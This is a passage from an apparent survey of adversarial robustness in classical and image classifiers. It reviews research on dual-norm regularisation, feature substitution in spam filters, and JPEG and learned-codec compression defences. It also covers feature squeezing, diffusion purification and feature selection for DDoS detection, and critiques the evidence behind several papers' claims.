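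*Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) also proposed more even weights, so that a spammer has to change more words to get a message through. But at that stage there was no precise justification for even weights, and it was unclear which attacks they would stop.

The dual norm answers this, as Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They build on an earlier proof that, under mild assumptions, training an SVM against worst-case perturbations in one norm is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. They compared five penalties:

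| Penalty on the weights | Typical weights | Attack that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Nearly equal in size, few zeros | L1 |
| L2 (the standard SVM) | Varied in size, few zeros | L2 |
| L1 | Many zeros | L∞ |
| Elastic net (L1 and L2 mixed) | Adjustable number of zeros | L2, with some loss of security |
| Octagonal (L1 and L∞ mixed) | Adjustable number of zeros | L1, with some loss of security |

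The main tests used spam and PDF malware. The spam filter checked for the presence of 200 words, and the malware detector counted 114 kinds of keyword in a file. The attacker knew the classifier completely and changed as few words or keywords as possible. In the malware test the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. The SVM with the L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly in both tasks, while the octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights.

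Demontis and colleagues had less evidence for attacks that change many features slightly. They altered an image of a handwritten 9 until the classifiers classified it as an 8. The L∞ and octagonal SVMs were more robust when the attack changed a few pixels a lot, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs were more robust when it changed many pixels a little. This agrees with the theory, but the example uses only one digit. They did not test L∞ attacks, where the theory favours the sparse classifier.

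They also defined a measure of weight evenness for a classifier with d features:

E = ‖w‖1 / (d · ‖w‖∞).

Evenness ranges from 1/d, when only one weight is non-zero, to 1, when all weights have the same size. If A has 99 additional features with zero weight, its evenness is 0.01, compared with 0.06 for C and 1 for B. C is more even than A but no safer under any of the three budgets, because d·E equals the safe radius in L1 divided by the safe radius in L∞. Evenness can therefore rise because the L1 radius grows, as in B, or because the L∞ radius shrinks, as in C.

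Evenness was also a poor guide to security in the malware test, where the octagonal SVM had a lower E than the standard SVM but was more secure. Demontis and colleagues explain that E allows for changes in both directions, while the attacker could only add keywords. A large weight on a keyword that indicates malware therefore does not help the attacker.

### Attackers who substitute features

The safe radius only accounts for the size of the attacker's change. A spammer also needs the altered message to keep its meaning, which they can often do by replacing a word with a synonym. Suppose a spam filter has a weight of 1 on "money" and 1 on "cash", and blocks any message that scores above 0.5. Replacing "money" with "cash" leaves the score at 1. If the designer drops "cash" because "money" alone catches nearly as much spam in the training data, the same replacement lowers the score to 0 and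 the message gets through.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call this a cross-substitution attack. They group features that an attacker can swap for one another, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a few letters, and measure the attacker's effort by the easiest substitution within each group. On the Enron email collection, evasion took much less effort by this measure than by one that counts every changed feature separately.

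They then ranked the words by how differently they occur in spam and in legitimate email, and trained classifiers on the top 5 to 1,000. Ordinary feature selection would stop at the number of words that minimized the error without an attacker. With an attacker, the best number tended to be higher. This happened for naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network, whether or not the attacker could substitute words, although substitution increased the error.

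One of their remedies reduces the number of features without dropping any words. It merges "money" and "cash" into a single feature that is on when either word appears, so exchanging them no longer changes the input. This worked well on the Enron data but relatively poorly on a second spam collection. Their other remedy trains a linear classifier against simulated attackers, with an L1 penalty to discourage unnecessary weights. It had the lowest error on all three data sets they used. The penalty still favoured a sparse classifier, but the number of non-zero weights rose as they gave the attacker more queries, because a stronger attacker made more words worth keeping.

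### Sparse weights and L∞ attacks

Images usually face L∞ or L2 attacks, and the two favour different weights. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, prove a theorem about linear classifiers before they turn to deep networks. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that the classifier has clean accuracy t on each. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. Then

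robust accuracy in L∞ ≤ t · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2ε‖w‖1).

A smaller L1 norm raises this limit, provided that the average scores of the two classes stay equally far apart. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If every input to classifier C has a margin of 1, the limit at ε = 0.5 is 34%, while the true robust accuracy is zero because every safe radius is 0.168. At ε = 0.1 the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain robust accuracy at all. The limit also depends on the L1 norm, not on how many weights are zero. A and B have the same norm, though B has a hundred times as many non-zero weights.

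For L2 attacks, Guo and colleagues calculate the average distance to the decision boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero. This average equals t · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖₂), which is largest when the weight vector w points along the difference between the two class averages. Setting some weights to zero usually turns w away from that direction.

Their experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s is consistent with both results. They started from linear classifiers with 99.17% clean accuracy, repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights, and retrained. Under a one-step L∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate. The average L2 distance found by DeepFool fell slightly in the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001, and began to decline well before clean accuracy did. The one-step attack is a strong test here because, ignoring the limits on pixel values,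 it is the best possible L∞ attack on a two-class linear model.

Adding features can also have opposite effects under the two norms. Ribeiro and Schön studied linear regression with more features than training examples, using the solution with the smallest L2 norm that fit the data. As they added features, the L2 norm of the weights fell but the L1 norm did not. In one of their simulations, the larger models were more robust to L2 attacks but less robust to L∞ attacks, even though their ordinary prediction error fell.

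*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives an upper bound on the damage from an attack whose norm does not match the one that training keeps small. With p features, the bound grows with √p, because the L1 norm of the weights can be up to √p times their L2 norm. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, √p is about 55.

Even against L∞ attacks, the sparsest weights are not always best. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data, as the numbers of features and training examples grow in a fixed ratio. An L1 penalty beat an L2 penalty when the attack budget ε was large and training examples were scarce. With one example per feature, the best penalty moved smoothly from L2 towards L1 as ε increased. A designer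 who expects only small perturbations therefore has less reason to force weights to zero.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) applies the dual-norm argument to principal component analysis (PCA), which describes an image by its coordinates along the directions in which the training images vary most. Each coordinate normally depends on every pixel, but in sparse PCA it depends on only a few, about 5% of the pixels in the paper's MNIST tests. If W is the matrix that computes the coordinates and u is the vector of a linear classifier's weights on them, the weights on the pixels are Wᵀu, and the safe radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of Wᵀu.

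The experiments used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier. Under a one-step L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under PGD. Sparse PCA also did better at telling grey-scale aeroplanes from frogs, and under L2 attacks, although the two methods performed similarly on MNIST when the L2 perturbations were small.

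The theory explains the L∞ results better than the L2 results. Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in W reduce both of the relevant norms, though they note that sparsity increases the safe radius only if it preserves the margin. But by their definitions, the rows of W have length 1 in both methods, and in ordinary PCA they are also at right angles to each other. The maximum factor by which ordinary PCA can stretch a perturbation in L2 is therefore exactly 1, and the maximum for sparse PCA cannot be smaller. Sparse PCA's L2 advantage must come from something else, perhaps larger margins or a smoother network after the projection. Sparse PCA also may not remove any pixels from the classifier's input, because it keeps at least 100 coordinates, each using about 39 of the 784 pixels, and together these may still cover the whole digit.

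### Where the linear argument stops

In a nonlinear network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it changes from one input to the next. Guo and colleagues use a known lower bound on the safe radius, which divides the gap between the two highest class scores by the fastest rate at which that gap can change near the input. Pruning can raise this bound without moving the nearest adversarial example further away, so a higher bound does not prove that a sparser network is harder to attack. In their experiments, moderately pruned deep networks became more robust in L2 as well as in L∞, unlike the linear classifiers.

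The benefit of spreading weight also depends on whether the features occur together. Every input contains every copy in B. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead considers features that are alternatives to one another. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions, with orthogonal centres of length √d. Each input lies near one centre, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes, as photographs of cars and of ships might both belong to the class "vehicle".

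Suppose there are d dimensions and k clusters, and a linear classifier combines the features by setting its weights to the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. At any centre the margin is d and the L2 norm of the weights is √(kd), so the safe radius, which is the margin divided by the norm, is √(d/k). With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, the radius is 10. If the classes have equally many clusters, no linear classifier has a larger radius at every centre. An attacker can change the classification by adding a little of every feature from the other class, without erasing the feature that is present.

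A network with one hidden unit per cluster can be robust to those small additions, because each unit responds only when its own feature is strongly present. Its safe radius is of order √d, however many clusters there are. But Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network makes each hidden unit average the centres instead, which leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). Removing features would not fix this, because each cluster needs its own feature. They also prove that training the network to predict the cluster, then combining the clusters into the two classes, restores a radius of order √d.

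## Compressing the input before classification

*One Bit Matters* ends with practical advice. Wang and colleagues recommend quantizing the training data more and more coarsely while measuring accuracy, and choosing the coarsest setting that costs little accuracy. With JPEG images, the procedure would be:

1. Compress every training image at a high quality setting, train the classifier on the results and record its accuracy.
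2. Lower the quality setting and repeat.
3. When accuracy starts to fall sharply, go back to the last setting before the drop.
4. Compress every future input at that setting before classifying it.

They expect this setting to remove the most noise and the least content, and so leave the classifier least vulnerable to attack. They prefer a fixed method such as JPEG to an autoencoder (a neural network trained to compress) because an attacker could target the autoencoder too.

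The paper plots clean accuracy against JPEG quality, which shows how much compression a classifier can tolerate. It does not test the procedure against an attack.

The plot repeats an experiment from *The Helmholtz Method* (Friedland, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by four of the same five authors. They trained networks with 0.70 to 1.69 million weights on CIFAR-10 images at different JPEG qualities. Clean accuracy hardly changed until the quality became very low, then dropped steeply. The smaller networks needed fewer passes through the training data and were sometimes more accurate. MP3 compression of 20,592 guitar recordings gave a similar curve. These results are useful evidence that classifiers don't need all the detail in their inputs, but the experiments didn't include attacks either.

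### What rounding does to a perturbation

The simplest form of lossy compression is bit-depth reduction, which allows each pixel fewer brightness levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits by computing

round( (2^i − 1) · x ) / (2^i − 1).

Three bits give eight levels, 0.143 apart. The table shows what happens to two pixels when an attacker raises each by 8/255, or 0.031.

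| Original value | Attacked value | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.430 | 0.461 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.490 | 0.521 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

Rounding removes the change to the first pixel but makes the change to the second more than four times as large. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 22% of them up to the next level, and each of those moves by 0.143. The average change is still 0.031, so a weighted sum of the pixels rises by about as much as it would have without rounding. The perturbation's L2 norm roughly doubles because the change is concentrated in fewer pixels.

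Rounding works much better when most values are far from a threshold. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to black or white. One-bit rounding turns values below 0.5 into 0 and the rest into 1, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) likewise warns that a poorly designed filter may enlarge the perturbation.

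JPEG rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. It separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides each pattern's strength by a number from a table and rounds the result. Lower quality settings use larger divisors, which discard more detail.

At quality 50, JPEG divides the strength of the finest brightness pattern by 99 and rounds the result. If an attacker raises that strength from 30 to 45, both values round to zero and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it from 45 to 60, the decoded strength jumps from 0 to 99. The coarsest pattern, which is the average brightness of the block, has a divisor of only 16. Brightening the whole block by 8 levels out of 255 raises its strength by 64, exactly four steps, so JPEG preserves the entire change. An attacker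 who knows about the codec can therefore use coarse patterns, or look for fine ones that are close to a rounding threshold.

Friedland and colleagues also use the divisors to estimate how much information a classifier needs. They calculate that 1.4 bits per pixel remain at quality 25 and conclude that this is enough for classification. But they calculate the number of bits lost as the logarithm of the sum of all 192 divisors. If every divisor were 1, JPEG would discard only fractions, yet this formula would give a loss of 7.6 bits per pixel. This problem affects the 1.4-bit figure but not the accuracy curve.

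### Feature squeezing as a filter and as a detector

Xu and colleagues start from much the same idea as *One Bit Matters*, that inputs contain unnecessary features that attackers can exploit. They tested bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, so a single altered pixel usually disappears. Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area.

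They ran up to eleven attacks on each dataset, with 100 images per attack. The attacker knew the network's weights but not that a filter was in use. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the attacks, for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
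| None | 2.27 | 94.84 | 2.78 | 69.70 |
| 5 bits per colour | 20.55 | 94.55 | 30.56 | 69.40 |
| 4 bits per colour | 44.82 | 93.11 | 52.11 | 68.00 |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | 77.27 | 89.29 | 68.11 | 65.40 |
| Non-local means | 53.00 | 91.18 | 57.11 | 65.40 |

The median filter's accuracy on ImageNet is higher under attack than on clean images only because the attacks started from images that the network had classified correctly.

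The filters did best against small perturbations. With four bits per colour, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 84% under the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, but only from 15% to 21% under the one-step attack, whose perturbations were about three times as long. A perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to undo, and the attacker had no reason to make it more robust. The type of perturbation also mattered. On MNIST, one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% under the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack, but left it at 0% under the L0 version, which changes a few pixels too much for rounding to undo.

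Xu and colleagues recommend classifying each image before and after filtering and comparing the two lists of class probabilities, rather than using a single filter on its own. They score each image by the sum of the absolute differences between the lists, which ranges from 0 to 2. With several filters, they take the highest score and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to reject at most about 5% of legitimate images.

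The best combinations detected 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 20.8% of the one-step ones. It would easily catch the grey image, because rounding would greatly change the network's output.

The detection rates were also measured against attackers who did not know about the filters. An informed attacker can optimise a perturbation to produce the same wrong answer before and after filtering, though this is harder than fooling the network once. Combining filters may not help much, since Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of defences were usually little stronger than their strongest member. Xu and colleagues write that adaptive attacks need further investigation.

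### JPEG against informed attackers

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG at quality 75, three-bit colour and three other transformations on ImageNet. The first of these three averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops. The second, total variation minimisation, kept a random half of the pixels and filled in the rest as smoothly as possible. The third, image quilting, rebuilt each picture from a library of a million clean patches.

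All five transformations partly undid attacks aimed at an ordinary network, and they worked much better once the network had been retrained on transformed images. Quilting then stopped 80–90% of attacks. But these adversarial examples had been made for the original network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, JPEG and three-bit colour offered little protection, even though the attacks still didn't account for the transformation. The 2018 procedure also trains on compressed images, so this result was already evidence against it.

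The other three transformations worked better, letting the network classify up to half of the attacked images correctly. Guo and colleagues attributed this to randomness and the difficulty of computing gradients, and recommended both as properties of a good defence. Both are also typical causes of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues later broke all five transformations. For JPEG and bit-depth reduction, they treated the transformation as the identity when computing gradients. For the random transformations, they also averaged the gradient over many random draws.

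Another way to attack JPEG is to replace its rounding step with a smooth approximation. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Richard Shin and Dawn Song did this in 2017 and bypassed the defence entirely. Later tests with the identity method gave similar results. In *GraCIAS* (2020), with a budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps, accuracy with JPEG was 9.82% on one ImageNet network and 0% on three others.

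*Feature Distillation* (2018) comes closest to testing the procedure in *One Bit Matters*, because it attacks JPEG at more than one quality. Against the identity method, JPEG at quality 75 had 0% robust accuracy. Lowering the quality to 10 raised this to 45%, but reduced clean accuracy from a baseline of 78% to 61%. Compression helped only after it had removed detail that the network needed, and the procedure would stop before that point. Training on compressed images might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The 45% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the identity poorly approximates a codec that changes the image heavily.

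### Learned codecs and realistic reconstruction

Räber and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of input compression so far. They placed JPEG and several learned codecs in front of standard ImageNet classifiers. A learned codec uses one neural network to turn an image into a short code and another to rebuild the image. Designers train it to minimise

number of bits + λ · distortion − β · realism.

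Distortion measures how much a rebuilt image differs from the original. Realism measures how closely rebuilt images as a group resemble natural photographs. A codec with low realism may turn distant leaves into a green blur, while a more realistic one generates plausible leaves that differ from the real ones.

The main attacks were versions of PGD that differed in how they got their gradients:

- **Classifier only:** the attacker ignores the codec.
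- **True gradient:** the attacker computes gradients through the codec, using a smooth version of JPEG.
- **Identity:** the attacker runs the codec but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged.
- **Imitation:** the attacker trains another network to imitate the codec and uses its gradients.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 classifier at a budget of 8/255.

| Codec | Clean | Classifier only | True gradient | Identity | Imitation |
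|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 10.01 | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | 61.53 | 56.84 | 6.65 | 32.19 | 7.98 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 57.59 | 9.01 | 27.24 | 4.98 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.14 | 8.60 | 33.58 | 12.12 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 50.77 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior's gradients were useless to the attack, and replacing them with random noise made no difference to the result. An evaluation that used only the true gradients would have made Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust, but the imitation attack reduced its accuracy to 0.02%. JPEG did little better, at 0.24%.

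Räber and colleagues tried two further attacks. In the first, they tried to make the codec distort the image as much as possible, the kind of attack Wang and colleagues feared for autoencoders. This left the realistic version of CRDR at 49.35% accuracy, so it was much weaker than attacking the codec and classifier together. The second attack took its gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting and lowered CRDR's accuracy to 21.18%, the figure they report in their main comparison.

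The attacks in the table used only ten steps, apart from the imitation attack, which used 100. On a subset of 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues gave the true-gradient attack more steps at the same budget:

| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

Most of CRDR's apparent robustness therefore disappears under a longer attack, and accuracy was still falling at 400 steps. The realistic version's advantage over the other version is more persistent. Its higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole difference, because it kept about 10% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, while the other version kept about 3%. At 4/255, the realistic version had 19.22% robust accuracy after 400 steps, and the other had 7.68%.

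Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain this advantage, because the loss varied about as irregularly around attacked images at both realism settings. But this irregularity was around six times as high as for the classifier alone, so attacks may still miss images that would fool CRDR. At 16/255, the imitation attack did more damage than the attack using the true gradient, which also suggests some masking.

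Repeated compression can hide gradients even more effectively. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but fell to 7.10% when the attacker computed them through only one.

These results don't fit well with the idea that discarding information is what protects a classifier. MRIC, another codec in the study, can make its reconstructions more realistic without changing the number of bits in the code. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 12.20% with low realism and 21.10% with high realism. The detail the decoder adds seems to matter as well as the information the encoder removes. Räber and colleagues suggest that invented detail hides the perturbation and that realistic images are closer to the classifier's training images.

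Räber and colleagues placed CRDR, at high quality and high realism, in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and robust accuracy fell for all eleven. At 8/255 the losses ranged from 5.1 to 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images. One model fell from 49.42% to 41.66% under attack, but only from 78.98% to 77.10% on clean images. If compression removed only what an attacker can exploit, it should have helped these already robust models.

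Robust accuracy fell by more than clean accuracy, so the codec made these models easier to attack as well as slightly less accurate. Gradient masking cannot explain the result, because it would have made the compressed versions appear more robust. Räber and colleagues suggest that the codec may discard features that robust models have learned to use, or that the models may be too closely fitted to uncompressed images and PGD noise. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

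### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It can also be used as a filter meant to turn an attacked image back into a natural one, a technique called adversarial purification. Like a realistic codec, it discards some detail and generates replacements. Räber and colleagues compare two purification methods with CRDR and with two adversarially trained networks, using ten-step attacks with a budget of 4/255.

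| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, Nie and colleagues (2022) | 75.48 | 38.71 |
| Diffusion, Lee and Kim (2023) | 66.21 | 42.15 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 |
| Adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 62.42 | 33.20 |
| Adversarial training, Wong and colleagues (2020) | 53.83 | 28.04 |

The diffusion methods do better, but these figures may be too high. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim developed a stronger attack that defeated the earlier purification method, then proposed an improved method. Räber and colleagues criticise them for testing their own defence only with the attack that had broken its predecessor. Ten steps is also a short attack, given how far CRDR's accuracy fell in longer ones.

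Longer tests take a lot of computing time. Lee and Kim's defence takes over an hour to process 100 images on a consumer graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Its output also varies from run to run, so the attacker has to average gradients over several runs. An attack using an imitation network failed completely at 8/255, probably because that network could not reproduce this variation.

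Räber and colleagues then attacked a reduced version of the defence, with only nine diffusion steps, so that they could compute gradients through all of it. They used 100 attack steps at 8/255 on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. Over the second half of the attack, the system classified an average of 28.1% of them correctly. Allowing for the images that it misclassifies without an attack, they estimate robust accuracy at 19.9%. That is more than twice CRDR's 8.86% after 100 steps, but 64 images give only a rough estimate. Even this small test took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. A diffusion defence may therefore have high robust accuracy partly because few researchers have the computing power to attack it properly.

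### When the attacker acts after compression

So far the attacker has altered the image before the defender compresses it. In practice, a messaging service might compress a photograph first, and an attacker might then alter the compressed copy before it reaches a classifier. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression makes this attack more effective. If C(x) is the compressed image, the classifier receives

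C(x) + η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker does not need gradients through the codec, because the perturbation η never passes through it. The budget ε limits only η, and the codec has already changed the image, so the total difference from the original can be larger than ε.

The order of compression and attack matters. A ResNet-18 network had 79.26% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A one-step attack reduced this to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked images with JPEG restored it to 45.86%. When the images were compressed before the attack instead, accuracy was only 8.46%. The recovery to 45.86% is not evidence that the defence works, because the attacker did not account for the JPEG step.

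It is harder to tell how much the compression itself contributes. Evans and colleagues state that the budgets were identical with and without compression, but their list of default settings gives different ones:

| Attack | Without compression | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
| PGD | ε = 2/255 (about 0.008), 5 steps | ε = 0.02, 10 steps |

The ImageNet results are reported without their own attack budgets. If the default settings apply, the attacks after JPEG had at least twice the budget of the others, and PGD also had twice as many steps. This could explain much of the difference for ResNet-50, whose accuracy under the one-step attack was 52.46% without compression and 32.64% after JPEG.

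The CIFAR-100 figures are also inconsistent. For ResNet-18 under the one-step attack, the paper reports 10.03% accuracy without compression and 8.46% after JPEG. One table lists the 10.03% under a budget of 0.03, but another lists both figures under 0.06, and the text gives 23.4% without compression at 0.03. In one comparison under PGD, JPEG weakened the attack instead of amplifying it, with accuracy rising from 0.01% without compression to 4.73%.

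The CIFAR-10 results are more favourable to the paper's claim. The one-step attack left ResNet-18 with 18.72% accuracy without compression and 13.14% after JPEG, even though the paper reports that the attack distorted the images less after JPEG.

Evans and colleagues argue that the effect occurs because compression moves images closer to the decision boundary. They sampled points around 100 correctly classified images and found that the network classified fewer of these points correctly as JPEG quality fell. Their explanation is plausible, since blurred or blocky images are often harder to classify. But in this experiment they perturbed each image before compressing it, whereas in their attack they compressed it first.

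They also offer a proof. A function has Lipschitz constant L near a point if changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. Let m be the classifier's margin on the compressed image, and let L_f and L_C be the constants of the classifier and the codec. Proposition 1 in the paper gives an upper bound on the safe radius r:

r ≤ m / (L_f · L_C).

The Lipschitz argument supports a lower bound instead, like the one for pruned networks in the previous section. If L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the answer cannot change until the perturbation's length reaches m / (L_f · L_C), but the true radius may be much larger. For example, suppose the margin is 1 and an input can move only left or right. Moving left raises the margin by 10 per unit, and moving right lowers it by 1 per unit. The Lipschitz constant is 10, so the proposition gives an upper bound of 0.1 on the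 radius, but the radius is 1.

Compression could therefore reduce m and this lower bound without bringing any adversarial example closer. The proposition also assumes that the codec has a finite Lipschitz constant, which JPEG does not have at its rounding thresholds. It concerns perturbations made before compression.

The most useful comparison involves six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, for which the paper states a single L∞ budget of 8/255. Applying JPEG compression before the PGD attack reduced accuracy by 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points more than PGD alone. One model, for example, had 41.24% accuracy under PGD alone and 36.74% when JPEG came first. The paper does not report these models' accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so some of the additional loss may come from JPEG alone. Räber and colleagues found losses of similar size on ImageNet with a different codec and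 with the attack before compression.

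## Selecting, masking and suppressing features

JPEG compression discards the same kinds of detail regardless of how the classifier uses them. A designer can also choose which individual features the classifier may use, at the input, inside the network, after training or in the training data. Some methods choose by comparing normal inputs with attacked ones, but they may remove only the features that one particular attack uses. Others use a measure such as variance or size instead of attack information, and may keep the features that an attacker can exploit.

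### Leading principal components

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), by Bhagoji and colleagues, proposes using PCA to keep only the k directions in which the training images vary most. The designer chooses k to retain a certain percentage of the variance. If x̄ is the average training image and the columns of U are the k directions, the defence computes

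z = Uᵀ(x − x̄) or x̂ = x̄ + Uz.

The classifier receives either the k coordinates in z or the rebuilt image x̂. On MNIST, for example, 20 coordinates might replace 784 pixels. The choice of directions uses neither attack information nor labels.

A linear classifier with two directions shows how removing a feature can improve robustness. Suppose an input has coordinates 1 and 0.01, and the weights are 1 and 3. The second direction adds only 0.03 to the margin of 1.03, but the classifier's output is three times as sensitive to changes in it as to changes in the first. The safe radius in L2 is 1.03/√10, or 0.33, with both directions and 1 without the second. The gain depends on the classifier giving a large weight to a direction that hardly varies, which may happen when training leaves its random starting weights in place.

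The projection also removes most of a perturbation made without accounting for it. On CIFAR-10, keeping the 216 directions that account for 95% of the variance would reduce a perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 directions to about 27% of its length. But an attacker who knows the projection can put the whole perturbation into the directions that remain. This takes no special technique, because the projection is linear and gradients pass through it exactly.

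*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested the defence this way, using targeted attacks (which aim for a particular wrong class) on 26 models. PCA made a small fully connected network harder to attack, but an undefended convolutional network was more secure still. To separate the effect of PCA from that of the architecture, the paper also placed PCA in front of a convolutional network, which took the rebuilt image as input, and found no benefit.

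One plausible explanation is that training leaves more weights unconstrained in a fully connected network than in a convolutional one. A unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, and training doesn't constrain how it responds to the many combinations of pixels that never vary in the training data. A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels and moves across the whole image, so training constrains nearly all its weights and leaves little for PCA to remove.

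*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that dimensionality reduction suits image classification poorly because classification needs detailed information about the image's content. It proposes using the technique for novelty detection instead, where a model learns what one class looks like and flags anything else. Novelty detection may need far fewer dimensions, which would let the designer remove more of the perturbation before the model stops working.

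If the classifier after the projection is linear, its safe radius can be calculated without running any attack. Steunou and colleagues extend the two-class formula to any number of classes. Let W be the projection matrix, u_c the weights of the chosen class and u_j those of a competitor. The safe radius in L∞ is the smallest value, over all competitors, of

(score of c − score of j) / ‖Wᵀ(u_c − u_j)‖₁.

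Suppose "dog" trails "cat" by 2 points and the norm for that pair is 10, while "truck" trails "cat" by 3 points with a norm of 30. The attacker needs a perturbation of 0.2 to reach "dog" but only 0.1 to reach "truck", although "dog" has the higher score. A designer could use this calculation to compare values of k, and the result would not depend on the strength of an attack.

### Features that an attacker can change

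The features of spam, malware and network traffic have meanings, so an analyst can judge which ones an attacker could alter and how difficult that would be. In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues studied a classifier that separates normal traffic from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a server with requests. The classifier made no mistakes on unaltered test data, but a one-step attack on the DDoS samples reduced its accuracy to 58.57%, plus or minus 15 points across five splits of the data.

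They proposed selecting features with attack information:

1. Train the classifier and run the one-step attack against it.
2. Measure how far the attack moves each feature.
3. Remove the feature that moves furthest, retrain and repeat.

The ranking is hard to interpret because a one-step attack moves every feature by the same ε, unless the feature has a zero gradient or is already at the end of its range. Converting the features back to their original units can also make the changes differ in size. None of these differences shows that a feature is especially useful to an attacker.

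McCarthy and colleagues also sorted the features by importance to the classifier and added them one at a time. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack tended to move in opposite directions. The best compromise used 20 features, with about 85% clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than with 19 or 21. Given the 15-point spread in the original result, some of that advantage may be chance. With fewer than five features, the classifier was wrong about 40% of the time, and the attack sometimes raised its accuracy because flipping a wrong answer in a two-class task makes it right.

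The 20 selected features include the source port, a number the sender's computer can choose freely. They also include the average time between packets, which an attacker cannot lengthen much without weakening the flood, and the size of the smallest packet the server sends back, which the attacker controls only indirectly. A one-step attack treats all three as equally easy to change. It may also push the average time between packets above the maximum, which is impossible in real traffic.

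An analyst would probably drop the source port first and keep the timing features, even if a gradient-based ranking reversed that order. The same reasoning applies to PDF malware, where attackers can add keywords more safely than they can remove them. This reasoning does not always favour deletion, because dropping a word from a spam filter can make it easier for a spammer to substitute a synonym.

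### DeepCloak

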